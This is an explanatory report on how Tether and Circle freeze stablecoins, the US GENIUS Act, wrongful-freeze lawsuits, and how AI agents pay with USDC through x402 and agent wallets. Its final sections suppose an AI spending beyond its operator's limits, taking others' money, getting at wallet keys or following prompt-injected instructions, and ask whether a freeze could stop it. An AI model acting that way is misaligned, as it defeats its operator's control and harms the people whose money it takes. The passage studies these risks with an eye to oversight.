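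Circle's frozen total is now roughly $1.3 billion, or 1.7 percent of USDC. AMLBot found 30 times as much frozen USDT as USDC in 2025, but after the theft the ratio fell to between five and six. As of 18 November, Binance had not said how much of the stolen money it had recovered, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

Circle's reversal rate is 27.6 percent, compared with Tether's 11.3 percent on Ethereum. Unlike Circle, Tether destroys some frozen balances, and it has little reason to release an address after doing so. If we exclude the 1,270 Ethereum addresses whose balances Tether has destroyed, and assume none of them is among the 345 released, its rate rises to 19.3 percent, which closes about half the gap.

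Legal orders may explain more of it, since Circle can lift a freeze once the order behind it ends, whether or not the freeze was justified. But some of Circle's reversals look like corrected errors. Monteoliva found that at least one released address belonged to Circle's own treasury.

### Were the released holders innocent?

Bitquery calls the addresses that Tether released a "false-positive population", meaning people whom Tether froze by mistake and let go once somebody looked. Its evidence is the labels that tracing companies attach to addresses they connect with crime:

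| | Labeled illicit at some time | Never labeled illicit |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 (0.3%) | 1,299 (99.7%) |
| Still frozen | 506 (5.2%) | 9,236 (94.8%) |

On Ethereum, a released address is 12 times less likely than a frozen one to have such a label, and on Tron it is 19 times less likely. These ratios are correct but are weak evidence that the released addresses were innocent, because few addresses in either group have a label. If a missing label meant that Tether had frozen an address by mistake, 95 percent of the addresses still frozen would be mistakes too. Bitquery doesn't claim that, and Tether may well hold police evidence that the tracing companies have never seen.

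Sanctions could account for much of the difference between the groups. Bitquery found 411 frozen addresses with a sanctions label, 180 of which are on OFAC's published list. Tether's policy is to freeze listed addresses, so it would rarely release one that is still listed. If all 411 are still frozen and are among the 506 in the table, removing them leaves about 1 percent of the frozen addresses with an illicit label, about three times the 0.3 percent for released addresses.

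Tether can also have good reasons to release an address it was right to freeze. Monteoliva suggests that the police may have dropped the case or may be ready to seize the tokens, which they can't move during a freeze. A dropped case might mean the holder was innocent, or only that nobody could prove guilt. Tether sometimes freezes a victim's wallet too. In July 2025 it froze $85,877 in the wallet of a user who had reported a hack, according to AMLBot. A freeze like that should end in a release, without anyone having labeled the victim a criminal.

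Still, some of the releases are very probably corrected mistakes. The 96 addresses that Tether released on 24 March 2025 held $34,160, an average of about $355. DailyCoin considers a batch correction or a coordinated legal challenge as explanations. The correction is much more likely, since few people would hire a lawyer over $355. In June 2026, Tether froze two Tron addresses and released them within the month, with their balances unchanged. BlockSec thinks either the owners quickly proved their case or the police corrected an error.

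Nobody outside Tether can say what share of the 1,303 releases corrected mistaken freezes, because the company doesn't publish its reasons. The number of mistaken freezes could also be higher than 1,303, since some innocent holders' addresses may still be frozen. Tether has frozen 1,477 addresses that held some USDT but less than $1,000, and many of their owners may have decided the money wasn't worth a dispute.

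## What the law requires of issuers and what a wrongly frozen holder can do

US law on freezing deals much more with an issuer's duties to the government than with its duties to holders. The main statute is the *Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act*, or GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the Tether and Circle freezes described so far.

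### What the GENIUS Act demands

Under the GENIUS Act, only a company formed in the United States and approved by a federal or state regulator may issue payment stablecoins there. Circle can seek approval this way. An approved issuer must have "technical capabilities, policies, and procedures to block, freeze, and reject" transactions that violate federal or state law. It must also comply with any "lawful order" and have the technology to do so.

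A lawful order has to meet several conditions:

- It is final and valid, and a court with jurisdiction or an authorized federal agency has issued it under federal law.
- It requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its own stablecoins.
- It specifies the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity".
- The law allows someone to challenge it through review or appeal.

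A detective's email asking Tether to freeze the address of the thief who robbed Carla would not qualify. The Wisconsin warrant that Circle refused to carry out probably wouldn't either, because a state judge signed it in a state case. Other laws may still require an issuer to obey a state court, but refusing would not put the issuer's federal approval at risk.

The word "burn" is awkward for Circle because its present code can't destroy a frozen balance. Circle could argue that it already has the capability to comply because it can replace the code. The statute doesn't settle whether that is enough.

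The word "final" could also cause trouble, because the fastest court orders are temporary, such as the restraining order that covered the USDC from the Binance theft. An issuer could argue that a temporary order isn't final, although ignoring a court would still be risky for other reasons. Congress put no deadline in the definition, so the Act doesn't specify whether an issuer must freeze tokens within an hour or a week.

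Before the Treasury blocks a foreign person's property, it must try to coordinate with approved issuers so that they can block the tokens effectively. This may help issuers act faster, although the Treasury doesn't have to warn them.

### How the Act treats Tether

Tether is based in El Salvador, which makes it a foreign issuer. The GENIUS Act puts pressure on such companies mainly through exchanges and other businesses that serve Americans. From January 2027, those businesses may offer a foreign stablecoin only if its issuer can and does comply with lawful orders.

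If Tether refused to carry out a federal freezing order, the Treasury could declare it noncompliant and notify it in writing. Tether would then have 30 days to comply. If it still refused, the Treasury would publish the finding and ban exchanges from facilitating USDT trading in the United States, starting 30 days later. An exchange that knowingly broke the ban could face a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation per day. Tether could face up to $1 million per violation per day if it knowingly kept offering USDT to the American public.

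The threat of a ban is strong, but the ban can't take effect until at least 60 days after the notice. The threat therefore gives Tether a reason to obey orders in general but does little to speed up any particular freeze. The Treasury can also waive the ban if it would harm the US financial system. Someone would surely argue that it would, because Tether holds a large quantity of Treasury bills and its token is the most widely used stablecoin.

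A stricter rule applies after 18 July 2028. Exchanges may then sell Americans a foreign stablecoin only if the Treasury finds the issuer's home-country rules comparable to American ones. The issuer must also register with a US regulator and hold enough reserves at US institutions to meet its American customers' demands. Reserves may be a bigger obstacle for Tether than freezing. It already has the code to freeze tokens, but its reserves include gold, bitcoin and secured loans, which are not on the Act's list of permitted reserves.

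Private payments are exempt from these limits on issuing and selling. Ana could still send Ben 100 USDT from her own wallet, as long as both were acting for themselves, for lawful purposes and without an intermediary.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Act leaves much of the detail to regulators, and the rules on freezing are among the last to be issued. On 21 October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final rule on reserves, redemption and licensing. The OCC left the duties on money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reports.

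OFAC and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's office against money laundering, proposed that separate rule on 8 April. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, it would be the first rule to explicitly require any group of Americans to run a sanctions compliance program. Until now, OFAC has punished people for violating sanctions but has not explicitly required them to have such a program.

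| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| OCC: reserves, redemption, licensing | Final, in force from 18 January 2027 |
| FinCEN and OFAC: money laundering and sanctions | Proposed in April 2026 |
| FinCEN and banking agencies: identifying customers | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Treasury: issuing, offering and selling stablecoins | Proposed in August 2026 |

Keely (2026) reports in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* that by 19 November the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had sent rules on stablecoin issuance and money laundering to the White House for final approval. FinCEN and OFAC proposed giving issuers 12 months to prepare, so even if they publish the final rule in December 2026, it won't bind issuers until December 2027 unless they shorten that period. By then, the statute's own requirement to obey lawful orders will have applied for almost a year.

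The proposals also create a practical problem for issuers, who would have to watch for illegal payments between people like Ana and Ben without having to know who they are. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers to Implement* (2026) describes compliance duties that run from a token's creation through its later trading among the public. But the June proposal would make issuers identify only the customers they deal with directly. Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) reports that the agencies provisionally rejected a duty to check every holder because they considered it unfeasible.

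The August proposal would extend liability under the Act to exchanges. Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026) reports that the proposal raises new compliance questions for foreign-issued stablecoins, which would affect exchanges that list USDT.

### Hong Kong and the European Union

Hong Kong is stricter about verifying holders' identities. Its Stablecoins Ordinance, in force since August 2025, requires issuers to hold a license from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Under the authority's guidance, someone must verify every holder's identity unless the issuer can show that its other controls work well enough. The guidance also treats blacklisting and freezing as normal token operations that an issuer must keep secure.

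The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has no direct equivalent of the American rule on lawful orders. Issuers in the EU must freeze tokens mainly under EU sanctions, which oblige everyone in the Union to freeze the funds of listed people, and under orders from national authorities. MiCA also gives anyone who holds a token tied to a single official currency the right to redeem it from the issuer at face value, which the usual terms of USDT do not. A European holder of frozen USDC can therefore argue that Circle owes her money, although she would still have to overcome the legal reason for the freeze.

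### Freezing when ordered and freezing on suspicion

The GENIUS Act tells an issuer to freeze when a court or agency orders it. It neither forbids freezing on suspicion nor clearly requires it, and the issuer's legal position differs a great deal between the two:

| Reason for the freeze | Must an American issuer act? | Main defense if the holder sues |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court order | Yes | It obeyed the court |
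| Entry on the SDN List | Yes | Sanctions law protects people who comply in good faith |
| Police request without an order | No | Its terms of service |
| Its own suspicion | No | Its terms of service |

Terms of service are the weakest of these defenses. A customer who has accepted Tether's terms may have agreed to freezes that Tether considers prudent. Ben received his tokens from Ana and never signed up with Tether, so he can argue that he never agreed to those terms. The GENIUS Act also leaves state consumer protection law in place, including rules established by court decisions.

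Issuers will have to monitor suspicious transactions and report them to the government, as banks do. US law protects a bank from lawsuits over such a report, but doesn't clearly protect it from lawsuits over holding on to the customer's money.

Issuers must have the capability and procedures to block illegal transactions. One could argue that this requires them to act on suspicion, because the duty does not mention an order and moving stolen tokens is often illegal. But the wording is about being able to block transactions, and Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* also describes the proposed rule as a duty to maintain technical capabilities. An issuer would still have to decide how much evidence it needs before using them.

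### Conduit's lawsuit against Tether

The payment company Conduit Technology is now testing in court whether Tether may freeze tokens on its own suspicion. On 24 September 2025, Tether froze a wallet where Conduit kept money for its daily operations. Conduit sued in federal court in New York on 5 October 2026, when the wallet still held about $2.76 million.

The dispute began with a Brazilian police investigation into two companies, Bull and Onix. Onix was a former customer of Conduit. According to *Tether'e milyon dolarlık USDT davası*, a Turkish news report on the complaint, Tether referred Conduit to the Brazilian federal police, who told Conduit that its wallet was not among the addresses they wanted frozen. If that is accurate, Conduit had nobody left to persuade, because the police had no freeze to withdraw and Tether had already sent Conduit to them.

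Conduit believes Tether's T3 unit added the wallet itself. Deman explains in *Bevroren USDT* that Conduit relies on a Brazilian filing from July 2026. According to Conduit, the filing indicates that T3 identified further addresses through its own analysis. The filing was not made public with the American complaint, so outsiders have only Conduit's description of it.

Conduit says it created the wallet on 20 May 2025, four weeks after Onix last used its platform on 22 April. These dates are its best evidence, because they mean Onix could not have paid into the wallet while it was still a customer. That makes a direct link unlikely, but Conduit could still have filled the wallet from an older one that had handled Onix's money. Conduit denies that the wallet ever held Onix's funds, and the public blockchain should help the court check this. Before the freeze, the wallet had processed 4,427 transactions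 with 78 counterparties, worth more than $1.1 billion, according to iProUP's *Empresa demanda a Tether y reclama u$s2,76 millones en USDT congelados*.

The complaint includes claims for conversion, unjust enrichment, breach of fiduciary duty and computer fraud. Conversion means wrongfully taking control of someone else's property, and seems to fit best. Tether didn't move the tokens, but it has kept Conduit from using them for more than a year. The computer fraud claim looks harder to win, since Tether used a function of its own smart contract.

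Conduit wants Tether to release the wallet, pay at least $2.76 million in damages and hand over the income it earned on the reserves behind the frozen tokens. If Tether earns about 3.6 percent on its reserves, as Circle does, that income would be around $100,000 a year. The harm Conduit describes is much larger. It says it had to lay off staff and close offices because it could not use the money.

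These are one side's allegations. Deman reports that Tether had not responded publicly by 7 October, and BTC-ECHO's *Tether wird verklagt* notes that no court has ruled on whether the freeze was lawful. If Conduit wins, Tether may need better evidence before it freezes an address without being asked. A win for Tether based on its terms may not help it against a holder who never accepted them.

### The lawsuit against Circle over Drift

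Circle, by contrast, faces a lawsuit for failing to freeze USDC taken in the Drift theft while the thieves were moving it.

The case is difficult for the victims because US courts don't usually hold a company responsible for failing to stop a stranger's crime. The victims have to show that Circle had a duty to protect them. They can point to its control over the token and the discretion to freeze that it reserves in its terms. Circle can answer that its terms allow it to freeze tokens but don't commit it to doing so, and that nobody had ordered a freeze.

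The GENIUS Act would not have given the victims a clear answer even if it had been in force. Circle would not have disobeyed a lawful order in the first hours, because none existed, but the Act does not give an issuer immunity merely because it waited for one.

### Should the law protect issuers that freeze in good faith?

An issuer can therefore face a lawsuit if it freezes too readily and another if it waits. The proposed remedy is a legal safe harbor, which would stop a holder from suing an issuer that froze tokens in good faith. (The GENIUS Act uses "safe harbor" for something else, namely limited exceptions to its licensing rules.)

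Supporters can point out that if Circle freezes an address before a judge has seen the case, it risks a lawsuit to protect somebody else's money and gets little in return. Legal protection would give it less reason to let a thief get away. The law already protects companies that freeze property in good faith to comply with sanctions, so there is a precedent for extending that protection to reported thefts.

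The strongest objection to a safe harbor is that innocent holders would bear the losses from wrongful freezes. Conduit has few options besides a lawsuit, and a broad safe harbor could take that away too. "Good faith" is also an easy standard to meet, since a compliance officer who believes a careless tracing report is acting in good faith. An issuer that can't be sued also has less reason to check the report.

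It is also unclear how much a safe harbor would change. Tether has frozen thousands of addresses without one, so the risk of lawsuits evidently doesn't stop it. A safe harbor might mainly protect Tether from people like Conduit. Circle is more likely to change its behavior, but only if fear of lawsuits is holding it back. Its chief executive also objects in principle to companies deciding whose money to freeze. And a safe harbor would permit freezes without requiring them, so issuers might still not act after the next theft.

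A narrow version would meet many of these objections. It could protect only freezes that follow a reported theft and last a few days, and require the issuer to give the holder a reason. Conduit could still sue under such a law, because Tether has kept Conduit's tokens frozen for over a year.

### Circle's freeze of 16 wallets

Requiring a court order does not prevent mistakes either. On the evening of 23 March 2026, Circle froze 16 Ethereum addresses at once because of an order in a sealed civil case in New York. The addresses belonged to operating businesses, including online casinos, currency brokers and payment processors. According to AMLBot, none was under sanctions, and Circle gave them no warning.

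The owners could not read the order because the case was sealed. The next day ZachXBT, the investigator who later criticized Circle over Drift, spoke to one of the businesses and published what he had learned. He argued that even a basic look at the blockchain would have shown that businesses used these wallets for everyday payments.

At first, nobody had publicly identified the owners of seven of the addresses. AMLBot recognized one as a bridge contract run by the DFINITY Foundation, which develops a blockchain called the Internet Computer. Thousands of people used the bridge, which represents USDC on that blockchain with a token called ckUSDC. After the freeze, every attempt to withdraw USDC to Ethereum failed, and a DFINITY developer confirmed the problem on a public forum on 25 March.

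AMLBot thinks the error came from software that groups addresses by their payments to one another. If several businesses under investigation had used the bridge, the software could have counted the bridge as one of their wallets. This is plausible, since DFINITY had publicly documented the address and a person checking the list could have found that documentation. But AMLBot didn't have the sealed evidence, so it can't show that this happened.

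On 26 March, Circle unfroze Goated.com's wallet, which held 130,966 USDC. The other 15 addresses, including the bridge, were still frozen that day. AMLBot believed one of the unidentified addresses belonged to a licensed exchange.

The GENIUS Act might not have prevented this. A list of 16 exact addresses meets its "reasonable particularity" requirement even if some of them are the wrong ones. Its requirement that the order be open to appeal is more useful, but a business that can't see a sealed order will struggle to explain what is wrong with it. Circle was better placed to object because its policy reserves the right to object for some shared addresses, but it would have had to notice that the address was a bridge.

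### The THORChain vaults

Tether reportedly reversed a similar freeze much faster, releasing THORChain's vaults within hours of freezing them on 9 October 2026. THORChain is a network that lets people swap coins between blockchains without an exchange, and its vaults hold many users' coins.

Thieves have used THORChain to convert stolen coins, so an investigator could have had a good reason to look at the vaults. But a freeze would also have blocked other users' money. Tether's quick release of the vaults suggests that it recognized this, though it may have had another reason. A well-known network with many users can attract attention within minutes. Conduit had lawyers and records, but it still waited a year and then sued.

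### Asking the issuer to lift a freeze

Suppose Tether freezes Ana's savings after she unknowingly accepts stolen USDT for a used car. She must first find out who wanted the freeze, because that determines who can end it. She can't find this on the blockchain, so she has to ask.

If an agency requested the freeze, EMM Legal advises Ana to contact the investigators and show that she received the money innocently. If the freeze is due to sanctions, the issuer generally can't release her tokens by itself. She would have to ask OFAC for a license or, if she is on its sanctions list, ask to be removed. If someone has confused her with a listed person, she can ask OFAC to correct the mistake.

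If Tether acted on its own, she asks Tether to unfreeze the tokens. EMM Legal says she will typically need documents that show where the money came from, what the payment was for and who ultimately owns the wallet. She should also show that her address was only close to suspicious activity and not involved in it. For the car, that could mean the advertisement, the sale contract, her messages with the buyer and a record of the transfer of ownership.

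Ana can prove that she controls the address by signing a message with her private key, since a freeze doesn't affect the key. But a thief who had copied the key could do the same, so she also needs records that link the address to her identity, such as a withdrawal from an exchange account in her name. A holder who has stayed anonymous must therefore reveal who she is to make a convincing claim.

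When Tether froze about $225 million in a trafficking and fraud investigation in 2023, it said it would work with US authorities to release any lawful wallets it had frozen by mistake, according to Exame's *Tether congela R$ 1 bilhão em USDT após pedido de autoridades*. The promise covered only that operation and did not give holders a right to a hearing or a deadline for an answer.

### Going to court

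If the petition fails, Ana can sue for the return of her tokens or for compensation. She would have to prove that she owns them, find a court with power over the issuer and pay for a lawyer. Suing makes sense for an amount like Conduit's $2.76 million, but probably not for a few hundred dollars.

She may also ask for an urgent injunction, a court order that stops Tether from destroying her balance while the case continues. EMM Legal warns that the time between a freeze and destruction can be short, but Tether usually waits months, so most holders should have time to act. Circle can't destroy a USDC holder's balance under its current code.

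If an issuer such as Circle froze the tokens under a court order, suing it for obeying the order is unlikely to work. The holder would instead ask the court to change the order, as the businesses in the March case could do. If she is neither the plaintiff nor the defendant, she may have to ask the judge for permission to join the case and to read the sealed papers.

EMM Legal recommends approaching Tether or the police before going to court because they can act faster. The firm sells help with such disputes, but its advice is sensible because a lawsuit can take years, while an issuer can unfreeze an address with one transaction.

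### Claiming innocent ownership in a forfeiture case

A holder can't rely on the issuer once the US government asks a court to take the tokens permanently. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property, and anyone who claims to own it must come forward. Prosecutors are now using this procedure for the $1.17 billion in USDC from the Binance theft.

The government must notify people who appear to have a claim. If it doesn't know who owns a blockchain address, it can't send the owner a letter and may have to rely on a notice on its forfeiture website. An owner who receives no letter generally has 60 days from the day the notice first appears online to file a claim. Someone who doesn't know about the case can easily miss that deadline.

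Ana's claim must identify her, the tokens she wants back and her legal interest in them, and she must sign it under penalty of perjury. An anonymous holder can't complete this first step. After Ana files, prosecutors can question her in writing about her identity and her relationship to the tokens.

The government must show that the tokens are more likely than not connected to a crime. If it succeeds, Ana can still win as an innocent owner, but now she has to prove her case. What she must prove depends on when she got the tokens:

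- If she already owned them when the crime took place, she must show that she didn't know about it, or that she did what she reasonably could to stop it once she found out.
- If she acquired them afterwards, she must show that she gave something of value for them and had no reasonable cause to believe they were subject to forfeiture.

Ana belongs in the second group. She traded a car for the tokens, and her paperwork would support her claim unless the price or the buyer's behavior should have made her suspicious. If she had received the tokens as a gift, she would usually lose, even if she was innocent.

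Ben's position is worse. He paid 50,000 USDT into a thief's frozen address for a car. If the car never arrived, the thief owes him money, but Ben probably no longer owns the tokens. The innocent-owner defense excludes people who have only a general unsecured claim, so he would need to convince the court that the thief's fraud gave him a right to those particular tokens.

As the victim of the original theft, Carla can also ask the Justice Department to pay her from the forfeited money. She must document her loss, and the department decides whether to pay.

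If Ana substantially wins a civil forfeiture case, the government generally has to pay her reasonable legal fees. It may also have to release a legitimate business's funds early if holding them would stop the business from operating and the owner meets several other conditions. Tether makes no comparable promises to people who ask it to lift a freeze.

People who use a bridge or a trading pool have a further problem proving ownership. Someone with ckUSDC, for example, doesn't control the Ethereum address that holds the USDC behind it. The bridge's operator could make a claim for all its users and show the court its records. If there is no operator, or it doesn't act, each user would have to prove that her stand-in tokens give her a legal share of the frozen balance.

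## How AI systems come to hold stablecoins

Anyone can receive USDC without giving a name, although a claimant in a forfeiture case has to give one. Creating an address requires only a private key, so software can hold a dollar stablecoin without a bank account.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks with little or no supervision. Several companies now sell wallets for agents, and agents have a common way to pay for things on the web.

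### One agent payment of one cent

Suppose Ana has an agent that researches companies for her, and it needs a record that costs one cent. It pays through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced and the Linux Foundation now maintains. The name comes from 402 "Payment Required", an old status code for web servers that had long lain dormant. Circle documents the exchange, which goes like this:

1. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the record.
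2. The server returns code 402 with the price, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to move 0.01 USDC to that address, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the signature itself or passes it to a facilitator, a company that submits such payments to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The USDC contract moves the cent, and the server returns the record with a confirmation.

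The whole exchange takes seconds and needs no human approval, according to *x402 payments*, a guide from Base, one of the blockchains where agents pay. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, or any ether, because the facilitator pays the fee. If Circle had frozen the address of Ana's agent, the payment would fail at step 5, when the contract checks its list of frozen addresses.

The blockchain doesn't show whether an AI made a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public system for registering agents, notes that an x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer that one party signs and another submits. Researchers therefore have to guess which transfers to count. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted only transfers submitted by known facilitators. They found $44.1 million in payments on Base over nine months.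 Without the filter, the total would have been $772 million, with only a few more transfers.

### How much of the traffic is real

The main figures in two recent counts are fairly close. Noah Hodge did the second count for TRM Labs, the tracing company that used to work with Tether.

| | Ling and colleagues | Hodge |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | May 2025 to about September 2026 |
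| Blockchains | Base and Solana | Base, Solana and Polygon |
| Payments | 186.2 million | 198.9 million |
| Value | $53.2 million | $52.7 million |

The total was slightly lower in the count that covered the longer period and the extra blockchain, probably because the two teams used different lists of facilitators. The average payment was under 30 cents in both counts.

Much of this payment activity is not commerce. Facilitators pay the network fees, so anyone can inflate the numbers almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments on Base would cost about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. They traced where each payment went and found that 21.2 percent served no economic purpose, because an address paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of addresses. Three addresses made 27.1 million payments to themselves, mostly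 in November 2025, and then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

Another 63.8 percent of payments stayed inside groups of addresses that shared a funder or an unlikely pattern in their names. In one group, 337 addresses started with 40 or 50 USDC each and made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. None paid an outside seller, and the hub sent 98 percent of what it received back to the funder. Payments within a group like this can't be read as purchases by independent customers, though Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the group need not be a fraud, since a wallet company might top up many customers' agents from one account.

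The dollar figures are less lopsided. After removing payments that served no economic purpose, Ling and colleagues had at most $20.3 million left on Base. They could trace only $187,861 of independent money to a seller in the main public catalog of x402 services. The real figure is somewhere in that very wide range, which can't be narrowed using blockchain data.

These figures cover whether the money reached somebody else. Whether an AI sent it is a separate question, which Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, tried to answer. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total to $25.6 million. He then applied two tests to the payers:

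- The loose test accepted any payer whose payments came through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount.
- The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller.

The loose test passed 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million (about $1.9 million), and the strict test passed 0.6 percent (about $154,000). Hodge puts agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict result much better than the loose one.

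Both tests can miss AI agents or mistake scripts for them. Hodge concedes that they miss an agent that pays one service the same price every time, because he treats that pattern as a simple script. They would also miss an agent that books flights, since its payments would average far more than a dollar. A script that pays varying prices would pass the loose test without any AI behind it. Visa's *Agentic Payments*, which relies on data from Artemis Analytics, also excludes payments identified as tests or wash activity from its totals, so there is little dispute that these numbers need screening.

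The counts are good evidence that agents buy very little through x402, but much weaker evidence of how many stablecoins AI systems hold. Neither count would include an agent that held 50,000 USDC and traded it on a pool through ordinary transfers.

USDC made up 99.6 percent of the money Hodge counted before any screening. So for agents that pay through x402, the issuer that can freeze their tokens is almost always Circle, which usually waits for a legal order before freezing them.

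### Who can stop the money before the issuer

An agent's payment needs a signature, but the agent doesn't have to hold the key that makes it. The key can be kept by the operator (the person or company that runs the agent), by a wallet company, or on the computer where the AI runs. Where the key is kept largely determines who has a chance to stop a bad payment before Circle or Tether has to.

| Where the key is | Who can stop a payment first | When this doesn't help |
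|---|---|---|
| With the operator | The operator, by refusing to sign or moving the tokens | The operator's software signs everything automatically |
| Split, with a wallet company involved | The wallet company or the operator, through limits and screening | The payment is within the limits, or the limits fail |
| On the AI's own computer | Whoever runs the computer, by shutting it down | Somebody else has a copy of the key |

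OwlTing, a payments company, sells a wallet of the first kind. The Paypers' *OwlTing launches AI agent wallet for stablecoin payments* reports that the user's own device creates and stores the keys, and that the agent can pay only within what the user has authorized. If Ana doesn't like what her agent is doing, she can withdraw that authority. This protects her only if the agent can't get the key on its own. An agent that can read every file on her laptop may in effect hold the key, even if the product is designed to prevent this.

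Circle's wallet for agents is of the second kind. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, the service splits the key into two shares, requires both to sign, and never shows either to the agent. Ana can set daily or monthly spending limits and list the addresses the agent may or may not pay. Circle also screens transfers against sanctions lists before they reach the blockchain. Circle's *Command reference* gives a default limit of 100 USDC a month, and a user can have up to five of these wallets.

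A limit of 100 USDC a month is a strong safeguard if it holds, because it caps the monthly loss whatever the agent does. It also applies before a payment is made, whereas a freeze stops only the tokens still at the address. The sanctions screening protects less against theft, since a thief's new address won't be on any list.

Under Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026), the user accepts that spending limits may not prevent every unintended payment. If a payment has no fixed amount when the agent authorizes it, Circle may only notify the user afterwards, for example by email. Splitting the key keeps the agent from copying it, but according to the terms, someone who takes over the agent could still steal the login details stored on its computer and use them to make payments.

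Circle can reject, delay or suspend requests made through its command-line tool, and it can close a user's access at any time. Because Circle also issues USDC, it can freeze USDC in an agent's wallet through the blacklist in the token contract, which works on an agent's address like any other. The terms could mislead a careless reader about this. They state that Circle's measures to block access to certain addresses or services for legal reasons don't enable it to freeze the assets in an agent's wallet, which may well be true of the wallet service.

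Tether supports the third arrangement. It released a free, open-source kit for building wallets that people, machines and AI agents can run on any device, and promised agents "direct custody of funds" (Tether, 2025). It did not mention spending limits in the announcement, though a developer could add them. If an AI runs such a wallet on a rented server, the server company can switch the machine off, but the tokens would stay at the address and anyone with a copy of the key could still send them.

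Converting the tokens into ordinary money may still involve an identity check. According to EconoTimes' *Transak Says Fiat Ramps Are Live in Tether’s Wallet Development Kit*, the payment company Transak connects Tether's kit to card and bank payments, and developers must complete a business sign-up before using such services with real customers. An agent doesn't go through that check if it spends its USDT on services sold for USDT.

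Tether also advertised self-custody as infrastructure that "cannot be abused or disrupted by centralized entities". That fairly describes bitcoin held in one of these wallets, but not USDT, because Tether is a centralized entity and can freeze it.

### The agent in the advertising and in the contract

Tether and Circle both promote the idea of AI agents holding their own money. When the kit came out, Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said he imagined agents with "the freedom to control their own finances". In April 2026 he predicted that "trillions of AI agents" would transact alongside people (PYMNTS, *Tether Introduces Digital Wallet to Promote Crypto Transactions*, 2026). On 11 May, Circle (2026) launched products that it said would help make agents "autonomous economic actors".

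Circle's terms of use, which carry the same date, take the opposite view. An agent may use the platform "solely as a tool" of a natural person, who must be at least 18, must not be under sanctions and must accept the terms before the agent starts. That person is responsible for everything the agent does, with or without specific instructions, and for any agents it creates. If the agent clicks "accept" on a contract, the contract binds the person.

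The terms fit the legal position better than the advertising does. Every procedure for recovering frozen tokens requires a person or company to make the claim, and under these terms there is one. If Circle froze the address of Ana's agent by mistake, Ana could ask Circle to unfreeze it, as she would with her own address. She might find it harder to show what the payments were for, because she didn't make them herself.

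The terms are much less useful for finding out what an agent is doing. Circle says it does not verify or monitor agents, or distinguish payments started by agents from those started by people. It also caps its total liability at $250. In effect, the contract leaves the user to supervise the agent and bear the risk.

These terms cover only Circle's agent platform, though, so nobody has to accept them merely to hold USDC. Hodge found that most participants in x402 don't use the public registries where an owner can claim an agent's address, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do. Many addresses may have no record that connects the agent to a responsible person.

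### Money that nobody meant an AI to have

So far the money has come from an operator who wanted the agent to have it. An AI could also earn money its operator didn't know about, spend more than the operator allowed, or take money from somebody else.

The x402 data gives some idea of what an AI could earn by selling services to other software. Ling and colleagues matched the 25,163 services advertised on Base to 811 receiving addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median one had earned $3.96 in its lifetime. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. Many of the highest earners were hubs paid by addresses in their own group.

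An AI could hardly pay for its own servers with that amount. But the figures mostly reflect a lack of customers. Two website operators generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates and together earned about $2,234, which is weak evidence of how much a capable AI with a useful product could earn. Such an AI could also sell to people, who spend far more than $11,000 a month, and accept ordinary transfers, which the x402 counts would miss.

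Circle's terms list several risks that could lead to unauthorized spending. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads, such as a seller's reply, and the AI follows them. The terms also mention faulty settings, stolen login details and agents that behave unpredictably. Circle lists these risks to avoid paying for the resulting losses, so the list is poor evidence of how often they occur.

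Payment records can't show that an AI obtained or moved money on its own either. A payment that an agent made against its operator's wishes carries the same valid signature as one the operator requested, and Circle acknowledges that it can't verify whether she authorized a request made with her login details. Besides the blockchain, an investigator would need the operator's instructions, the AI's logs, and evidence that no person held the key and chose the payments. Hodge's strict test falls far short of this standard and wasn't meant to meet it. It finds addresses that pay the way he expects an agent to pay, and almost all of those agents may be doing what their operators want.

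An AI needs a wallet it can use before it can acquire money on its own, but people fund such wallets and decide how much to put in them. Circle advertises "self-running AI agents" and Tether calls its kit the rational choice for "the digital entities of tomorrow", but neither phrase is evidence that an AI has acquired money without a person's help.

The blacklists are a poor record of AI misconduct because they don't include reasons. Outsiders can't tell from them whether an issuer has ever frozen an address because an AI controlled it. Circle's access denial policy doesn't list AI control as a ground, though Tether's broader terms would cover it. An issuer would more likely act on a reported theft or a court order, and it might never learn that the holder was an AI.

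## Whether a freeze would stop an AI that holds stablecoins

There is no known case of Tether or Circle freezing an address because an AI controlled it. The best available evidence comes from freezes aimed at people. A freeze would stop an AI only if six things happened in this order:

1. Somebody notices what the AI is doing.
2. Somebody works out which addresses it controls.
3. The issuer has a ground for freezing those addresses.
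4. The issuer acts before the tokens leave.
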